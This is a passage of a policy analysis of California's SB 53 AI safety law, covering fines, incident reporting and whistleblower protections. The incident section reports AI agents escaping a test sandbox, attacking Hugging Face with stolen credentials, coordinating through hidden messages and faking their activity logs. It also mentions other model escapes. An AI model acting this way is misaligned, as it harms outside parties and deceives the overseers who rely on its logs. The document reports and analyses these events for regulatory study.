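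### Europe's percentages and California's multiplication

The European Union's AI Act ties its maximum fines to the size of the company. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The often quoted maximum of 7% applies to uses of AI that the act prohibits. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the act allowed the Commission to impose fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

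For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the 3% maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's cap per violation. With a 30% chance of paying that maximum, the expected fine would be $450 million, and the Commission would not need to find hundreds of violations to impose it. A fast-growing company would face a lower maximum than its current sales suggest, because the EU AI Act uses the previous year's turnover. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, so it will probably impose the full 3% only rarely.

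The European rules may strengthen the American ones indirectly. If a developer sells the same model in Europe and one decision breaks both laws, the possible European fine becomes part of L. SB 53's fine would then add little to the total penalty, though its disclosures could still help expose the breach.

California's Unfair Competition Law can also produce large totals from small fines. The California Attorney General's *Civil Fraud* page lists a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation and an injunction. Under *Section 17206* of the state's Business and Professions Code, the court must impose a penalty for each violation. The court sets the amount based on factors such as the seriousness and length of the misconduct and the defendant's net worth. The state's November suit against OpenAI relies partly on this law.

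The largest total penalties come from cases with many violations, such as California's case against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over pelvic mesh, an implant for incontinence and organ prolapse. The state accused the companies of hiding the mesh's risks from doctors and patients. The appeal court's opinion, *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, notes that some of the implants' instructions warned of "transient leg pain" and "transitory local irritation", although company witnesses conceded that the products could cause chronic pain.

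The trial judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the state's false advertising law, according to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. He fined the companies $1,250 for each violation, half the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, for a total of nearly $344 million. Courthouse News reported that the state had asked for $1 billion and that the two companies were worth $72 billion by an agreed estimate. The total was less than half of one percent of their value, even though the law lets a judge take a defendant's wealth into account.

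The Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment in April 2022 but struck out nearly $42 million in penalties for what sales staff had allegedly told doctors in conversations, at lunches and at health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what they had said. To establish a high count of violations, a state therefore needs proof for each type. That proof should be easier to get for a published framework or system card than for a private assurance to a customer.

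If the developer in the $100 million example had a 30% chance of paying a fine as large as the original judgment, the expected fine would be about $103 million, just enough to deter it. With the judgment as reduced on appeal, the expected fine would be about $91 million, which is too little. The process was also slow. The National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month* dates the lawsuit to 2016 and the trial court's ruling to January 2020. The judge's *Statement of Decision* mentions an agreement between the parties, effective from October 2012, to pause the time limit for suing. The appeal ruling came nine and a half years after that agreement took effect.

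In the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the number of violations should depend on how many consumers a company advertised to, not how many communications it sent. That rule might help a manufacturer that repeatedly sends brochures to the same doctors, but it could hurt an AI developer, because a single web page can mislead millions of people. At $2,500 per violation and a 30% chance of paying, the expected penalty for 133,334 violations would exceed a $100 million gain. A popular chatbot could have that many users in one Californian city.

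### What small fines do in practice

Becker's model predicts that any fine will reduce the conduct it punishes, if only a little. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that a fine increased late pickups at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks they recorded how many parents at ten centres collected their children late. Six centres, chosen at random, then began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parent came ten or more minutes late, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

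The six centres averaged 8 late parents a week each before the fine, about 16 while it applied and nearly 19 after they dropped it. In the four centres with no fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini explain the rise by what parents learned from the fine. The contract with the centre gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared something unpleasant, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. The fine gave parents reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Removing it did not bring back the old uncertainty, so they kept coming late.

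The day-care fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee, and about 0.015% of the average Israeli's yearly salary at the time. SB 53's maximum fine is about one-seventh as large relative to OpenAI's revenue as the day-care fine was relative to that salary. The researchers do not claim that every fine works this way, and they think a very large one would have stopped the lateness. Later research on day-care and tax fines has found cases where a fine reduced the behaviour, as the standard model predicts.

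SB 53 could have a similar effect on developers. Before 2026, a company that broke a public safety promise could not be sure whether it would face a hostile new law, a lawsuit or nothing. Now it knows that the statutory penalty is at most $1 million per violation. However, the statute leaves other laws in force, and the suit against OpenAI shows that developers could face worse than a $1 million fine. That makes them less likely to treat the fine as the price of breaking a promise.

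Research on pollution offers more hope that small fines can work. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, compared violations of discharge limits at 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996 with official records of inspections and fines. The mills reported their discharges every month. Over the nine years they committed 423 violations, and regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Yet one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year.

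The fines averaged about $2,700 per violation, which seems far too little to explain such a large response. Shimshack and Ward attribute most of the response to the regulator's reputation. Other mills in the state reacted almost as strongly as the one that paid, apparently because they learned from the fine that the regulator was willing to punish. In terms of the formula, a fine on one mill raised every mill's estimate of p. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had a much smaller effect than an extra fine.

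Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that fines led even many mills already discharging less than the limit to cut their pollution further. Gray and Shimshack's review of the wider research, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (2011), concludes that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. The maximum penalty can matter too. Shimshack and Ward cite a study by Sarah Stafford that found fewer hazardous-waste violations after a rule change raised the maximum penalty.

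A $48,000 fine might not work on an AI company, because the mills' regulators had much better information than AI regulators do. Every large mill had to measure its own discharge and report it monthly, inspectors visited about once a year, and employees who falsified the figures could go to jail. A regulator could compare each number with a limit in the mill's permit. A mill that broke its limit was mainly uncertain about whether regulators would fine it, and a single fine could change its mind about that.

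AI developers' disclosures are much harder to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data, including another California statute, and finds an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that their disclosures are accurate. An outsider who can only query a finished model can seldom confirm what went into it. A company's account of its internal safety tests is similarly hard to check. If developers think the state would never discover a particular breach, a fine on a rival for a more visible one won't change their estimate of p very much.

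Pollution regulators can also do more than fine companies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 2011 fiscal year cost companies $168 million in fines but required them to spend about $19 billion on controlling pollution. Courts also sentenced managers to a combined 89 years in prison for environmental crimes. A company that has to install pollution controls anyway gains little by delaying. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so a developer that skipped a test could pay the fine and keep its lead. An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law comes closer to the EPA's powers.

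Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, find that inspections and penalties have important deterrent effects, but conclude that deterrence does not fully explain how companies behave. Some firms comply even when the expected penalty is too low to make them. An AI developer may likewise keep a promise because its staff believe in it or its customers demand it. This is one reason that simply comparing fines with profits could underestimate compliance. Such compliance is at risk, however, when keeping the promise means losing a lead over competitors worth tens of millions of dollars.

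Of the lessons from the paper mills, the one about reputation applies best to AI. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of companies, and all of them will study the first contested judgment under its penalty section. That judgment will change their estimate of p and could give them their first reliable estimate of n. A breach lasting three months can cost a developer about $90 million if the court counts violations by the day, but $2 million if it counts one violation for each duty. If the court chooses the lower count, developers may decide, like the parents in Haifa, that they can afford the fine.

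## Whether incident reports would reveal a breach

A fine deters a developer only if the state is likely to find out about the breach. Most of the documents that SB 53 requires describe a developer's plans and tests, but in a critical safety incident report the developer has to tell the state that something went wrong. The law requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the form to cover whether the developer was following its frontier AI framework at the time. An investigator would have to work that out separately, and a developer that skipped a promised test without causing an incident would have nothing to report.

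### The path of a report

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The developer files through an online portal, which also takes the confidential summaries of risk from models used internally, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

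The separate 24-hour warning, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, goes to the police or another suitable authority. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, explains that such authorities can respond faster than Cal OES. The developer would still have to send Cal OES its ordinary report within 15 days.

The 24-hour duty applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, and most kinds of event count only after they have caused harm. If an escaped model were about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, its developer might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until a patient was injured.

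Cal OES may share a report with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, finds it unclear what consequences a report would have.

The anonymous yearly summaries that begin in 2027 go to the Legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. A July 2025 version of the bill required the attorney general to write them, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time. The attorney general, the only official who can sue, would then have had to know what was in the incident reports. Under the final act, the attorney general summarises only reports from employees.

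### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one of them can occur before anyone has come to harm.

| Kind of incident | Harm that must already have happened |
|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm from a risk that the act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
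| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the way it does so must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The injury requirement can exclude even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of California's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this heading until somebody died or was injured as a result. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which also covers thefts that lead to property damage.

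Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis of September 2025. They limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", removed models below the computing threshold, and replaced public risk assessments of developers' internal models with confidential summaries.

A short list spares developers from reporting every failed safeguard and a state office from reading all the reports. But it poorly suits the system's purpose, which the same committee analysis describes as catching potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". According to the act's findings, reports should help the government respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. For three of the four kinds of incident, the state will learn of such a capability only after it has hurt someone or caused enormous damage.

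### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages.

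The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a computer connected to the internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

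The agents also worked together on the attack. John Lindsay of OpenAI told state legislators that agents in separate sandboxes had improvised a way to pass information to each other through software called Artifactory, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found this message board and 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

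Accounts of how long the incident lasted differ because they measure different things. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the legislators' hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, starting from the models' first foothold on the open internet. The California Attorney General says the attack on Hugging Face itself lasted about two and a half days.

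Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected the intrusion and shut it down. It announced the attack on 16 July, describing an "agentic attacker" without saying whose agents were involved. OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened. The attorney general alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. Lindsay told the legislators that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agents had reached its own customers' data or taken Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale.

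### Whether California's law required a report

Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES official who told the August hearing that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold, did not go through the four kinds of incident. Others at the hearing seem to have overlooked one kind, deception. The background paper describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair, also left out deception when she listed the thresholds for Snow.

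The attack clearly fell outside the weight-theft category, since published accounts describe stolen credentials and a search for test answers. The loss-of-control category fits better, because OpenAI admits that it lost control of its models. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no published account reports an injury. An injury to one person would have been enough, for example if the agents had disrupted a clinic's computers on their way to Hugging Face and a patient had been hurt.

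The agents' conduct fits the act's description of catastrophic harm in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far too small to qualify. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen or corrupted data could count toward the total, but no account suggests losses close to $1 billion.

The best argument for a report is that agents that fake their own activity logs deceive whoever relies on those logs, in this case OpenAI, and make its monitoring less effective. The statute excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. That exclusion is narrower than KQED's account, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could answer that hackers normally cover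 their tracks, so a hacking test with the safeguards off invites this kind of deception.

Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents hid some of what they were doing while they attacked a real company for days, and a more capable group might do the same to a power grid. But Lindsay told the hearing that the attack had needed three conditions that do not represent normal use: the improvised message channel, an unusually persistent unreleased model, and tests with reduced safeguards. A court could reasonably side with either party, but none has considered the point. Snow gave his answer on 10 August, about two weeks before METR published its findings on the faked logs.

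The deadline is just as open to argument. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so a 15-day deadline counted from then would have expired on 5 August. Five days later, Lindsay told the legislators that he could not yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the event because OpenAI had not finished its investigation. A developer in that position can argue that the 15 days have not started, because it has discovered an attack but not yet a critical safety incident.

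### The same attack under European and New York law

OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office about the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under the EU AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. It sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

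California's SB 53 applies to a frontier model whether or not its developer has released it, and its form specifically covers internal use. The European duties are narrower in this respect, because they apply to models that a company has put on the EU market. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If an unreleased model had acted alone, it would have been harder to argue that the European rules required a report.

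New York's act was not yet in force in July 2026, but it would probably have led to the same result as California's. Cooley points out that the final version copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the attack would again have been far too small to count as catastrophic harm. The argument about deception would again have been the strongest. But New York's 72-hour deadline would have put more pressure on OpenAI. If the company knew by 21 July that agents had faked their logs, and that was enough for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, it would have had to report by 24 July, even if its investigation was unfinished.

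New York could also close the gap more easily, because its regulator can write new rules. In California, only the Legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but that requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

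### Why a developer might not look

Under all these laws, the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. In California, it must explain to Cal OES why a reported incident qualifies, but it doesn't have to justify leaving other events out or keep a list of near misses for the state to inspect. If it wrongly leaves out an event, the state can't object until it learns of the event from someone else.

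The maximum fine for not reporting an incident has an expected cost of $300,000, assuming the 30% chance of having to pay from the earlier examples. A developer that expects a report to cost it more than that, through official scrutiny or a delayed release, would save money by staying silent. Confidentiality makes developers more willing to report, because a report costs them less if customers and rivals never see it, but it also prevents the public from pressing the developer to explain itself.

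A developer is even safer if it doesn't look for incidents, because the 15 days run from discovery and never start for an incident it doesn't discover. Better monitoring would uncover more events that it might have to report, while poor monitoring would let it truthfully say that it knew of none. Even a leading company can fail to notice an incident. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another business for days, and OpenAI heard about the attack from the victim.

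Two things work against this incentive. First, an escaped agent can damage the company that built it, so developers have their own reasons to watch their models. The attorney general's complaint describes another episode in which a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Second, a developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that promises continuous monitoring in its framework but doesn't do it has violated the framework, even if it never discovers an incident.

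Victims can also report incidents, but Cal OES does not have to review their reports. A victim also may not know what attacked it. Hugging Face could tell that its attacker was an AI agent, but its announcement did not identify the agent's developer, and a company with weaker defences might not have noticed the attack.

### What voluntary disclosure achieved in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the state learned more from the companies' own announcements than it did through the law. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the state's information about the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosures, not from any required reports. Bauer-Kahan replied that these disclosures were probably more helpful than anything California would receive under SB 53.

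One disclosure also led to others. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open although Claude had been told it had none, and the organisations' names resembled those of the invented targets. Meta also disclosed an intrusion by its own AI. None of these events triggered a report under SB 53. One of Anthropic's cases involved a model below the frontier, for which the act encourages but does not require reports.

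The publicity also had some effect on the state. Snow said his office had since briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations and was drawing up standard procedures for handling serious reports. By then, the law had been in force for seven months.

It is hard to say how much companies would have disclosed without outside pressure. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI came forward, so the story was likely to come out in some form. But OpenAI had disclosed a different escape one day earlier, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That disclosure is better evidence that the company was willing to volunteer bad news.

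A company that discloses voluntarily can also decide what to leave out. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to investigate the attack, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, the subjects where an investigator would most expect to find a broken promise. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not made public.

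The attorney general, who later sued OpenAI over the attack, says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says it refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. These are allegations in a lawsuit. If the figure is right, most of those incidents were probably too harmless to meet even a much broader definition, but the state had no routine way to check. Ziosi and colleagues, who generally support SB 53's approach, say California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

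The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could supply some of that information. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its research models after the July attack, it had to send Cal OES a summary, even if the attack was not a reportable incident. But the duty covers only assessments that a developer chooses to make or has promised in its framework, and the summaries are confidential.

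Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often developers use the incident portal. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether it had received any reports, he said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents, but gave no number. California does not appear to have published a count by early December 2026, and the act does not require one before the first yearly report. If that report shows no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had nothing serious to report or had failed to look. A single incident would show that one developer had been willing to file, though the report could not name that developer.

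## Whether employees can safely report a breach

California has no inspectors inside AI companies. When a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, the people who would have run the test are the most likely to know. If one of them can safely tell the attorney general, the chance of detection in the deterrence formula rises without the state hiring anyone.

Until 2026, an employee who reported that an AI developer had broken its own safety policy had little legal protection. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report violations of law, but the working group that Governor Newsom convened pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow their safety frameworks, so any of their employees, whatever their job,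 can report a breach of the framework as a violation of law.

### Who the law protects

SB 53 adds further protection for covered employees, whom it defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee may report a violation of the act. Even if the company has broken no law, the employee may also report a catastrophic risk that puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, so an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection.

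It is unclear how many people this definition includes. LawAI suggests that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, since critical safety incidents include some thefts of model weights. But a court could limit it to the few people who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but lawful can't be sure how a judge would read it.

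Reporting a danger is also harder than reporting a violation, because the danger must meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that, read literally, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, in San Francisco Public Press, quotes Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy as saying that an employee would need "a crystal ball". She overstated the burden when she said that the employee must be able to prove the danger. The act protects reports of violations and of future catastrophic dangers even if no one has been harmed, so the article also goes too far when it classes reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected.

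In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made the opposite complaint. They said that existing law already protected AI workers, and that people could disagree about what counts as a substantial danger, especially in experimental research. The first claim was right about framework breaches, which section 1102.5 would have covered as soon as the framework became binding, but that section would not have covered a grave danger that broke no rule.

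### A safety researcher reports a skipped test

Suppose a large frontier developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. A researcher on its safety team can find no record of that test for a model released last week. Before reporting this, the researcher should check which document contains the promise. Breaking a promise made only in a voluntary policy may not violate SB 53. If the developer's framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the researcher will find it harder to show reasonable cause.

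The researcher could first report the breach to a manager. SB 53 protects a report to anyone with authority over the researcher, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't expressly protect a conversation with a colleague who has no such authority.

The company must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously. It has to send the researcher monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. But if only five people could have noticed the missing test, the company may easily guess who reported it, and LawAI finds no explicit ban on trying to identify the person. The researcher needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but if the company identifies and punishes them, SB 53's ban on retaliation protects them only if they meet the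 higher standard of reasonable cause. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold don't have to provide the channel.

The attorney general is the most useful outside recipient because no other official can sue for SB 53's penalties. The researcher can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the outside channels for lacking any guarantee of confidentiality, but according to the Assembly committee's account of the hotline law, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. It is less certain whether the name stays confidential after that. The attorney general may share employee reports with other agencies, the Legislature or the federal government, though the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

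SB 53 also protects reports to a "federal authority", which it doesn't define. LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. SB 53 doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services, but section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations to any government agency. The researcher would therefore be protected if they reported the skipped test to that office, but not clearly protected if they reported a danger that broke no law.

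Protection ends when the researcher goes to a journalist, a watchdog group or the public. LawAI found no express protection for public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. This weakens the argument that publicity will discipline developers, because employees have the most evidence about a company's safety work and can't safely share it with the outsiders who are supposed to judge that work.

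The company can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

### The same report from a contractor

Now suppose the person who notices the missing test is an outside red-teamer, a contractor hired to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it. The developer had booked the red-teamer to run the biological weapons test, then cancelled.

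The contractor can tell a manager, call the attorney general or, if there has been a critical safety incident, file a public report with the Office of Emergency Services. But neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 stops the developer from ending the contract in response. SB 53's ban on gagging agreements doesn't help either, because it applies only to covered employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee, but the contractor would have to risk losing the contract before knowing whether a court would agree.

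| Who receives the report of the skipped test | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with authority over the person | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Attorney general | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Office of Emergency Services | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected |
| Journalist or the public | No express protection | No express protection | Not protected |

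SB 53 lost its protections for contractors late in its passage. The bill was at first mainly about whistleblowers and public computing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as all employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced that list with the present definition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly committee noted that the change left red-teamers and auditors unprotected. Yet the law still relies on outside testers, because it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

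Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that AI companies worried about their trade secrets and reputations, and that if too many people qualified for the protections, more of them might use them unfairly. These concerns are a reason to limit what contractors may disclose and to whom, but a weaker reason to deny protection to a contractor who tells only the attorney general, whose office can keep the report from the public. Wiener, asked soon after the bill passed why the amendments had been made, said he could not recall the details.

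### If the company retaliates

Suppose the developer fires the safety researcher a month after the report and blames poor performance. The researcher first has to show by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, that the report contributed to the firing. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired the researcher anyway. This helps employees because companies seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a report.

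The researcher can also ask for a temporary injunction, which might keep them in their job while the case continues. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. It must also consider whether the firing would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal.

If the researcher wins, the court may make the company pay the researcher's lawyers. The new sections don't list damages, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* expects litigation over what a successful employee can recover. LawAI, however, believes that existing labour law entitles the researcher to damages. The Tech Policy Press article also criticises the lack of a proper time limit for suing.

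The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. At OpenAI's November 2026 revenue rate, that is about six seconds of sales. The threat of a private lawsuit probably matters far more to a large developer, but it depends on an employee being willing to spend years suing a former employer.

Two disputes show how such cases might go. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his calls for safety mechanisms and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety. SB 53 was not yet in force, so Kim relies on older California law, which protects employees who report illegality. His complaint therefore ties safety to illegality, arguing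 that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law. Under SB 53, a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger today would not have to make that connection. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the allegations remain unproven.

The second dispute began in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in the preceding weeks she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof was designed for disputes over motive like this one. But it applies only if the original report was protected, and concerns about child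 safety would rarely involve a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. She would probably have needed to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

### New York and Congress

Amendments in March 2026 removed the whistleblower protections from New York's RAISE Act. Employees there rely on the state's general labour law, which in some ways is better than California's. LawAI notes that it covers contractors, and that it protects reports of serious dangers to public health or safety even if the danger threatens only one person and no law has been broken. A red-teamer could therefore be protected in New York but not in San Francisco. From January 2027, a developer that breaks its framework will also violate New York law, which will give workers a clearer basis for reporting it.

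A federal law could reduce these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The same month, Rep. Obernolte's office released a discussion draft of a wider federal AI law that includes a section on retaliation. None of these proposals had become law by late August 2026.

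Grassley's bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Employees could report to Congress, regulators or managers, and companies could not force them to take retaliation claims to private arbitration. An employee who won could get their job back, along with double back pay, interest and compensation.

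The bill would do less for the researcher in the example. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill protects reports of violations of federal law but not of state law. If skipping the test broke only SB 53, it would not count as a violation, and the researcher would have to argue that it created a substantial danger. The bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger, so the company could defend itself by pointing to a token response. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove that condition.

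They also want it to cover people who test models for independent organisations, often through unpaid partnerships with developers. These testers are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, suggests that such gaps matter. Its whistleblower section protected employees of publicly traded companies. According to Senators Patrick Leahy and Grassley, who wrote the section, the Department of Labor read it so narrowly that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010.

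### What silence is worth

Even strong protection may not be enough for an employee who holds shares worth millions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that year that departing staff also had to keep the agreement secret.

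SB 53 would now stop a developer from using such an agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the attorney general. It does not mention agreements that make employees give up shares if they criticise the company publicly, and its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees.

A current employee who reports a breach can lose shares too. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in unvested shares, which they will receive only if they remain with the company. The company illegally fires them for reporting, and they spend a year out of work. Grassley's bill would give them $600,000 in double back pay. If the court did not compensate them for the shares, they would still be $1.7 million worse off than if they had kept quiet. Gitau and colleagues say that the law on unvested shares is unsettled, and ask Congress to cover these shares explicitly.

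Money does not silence every AI employee. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026 and warned about the technology's risks. By October, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). But a general warning about AI is less useful to an attorney general than a dated record of a missing test, and an employee takes a greater legal risk by revealing such a record in public.

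### Paying informants

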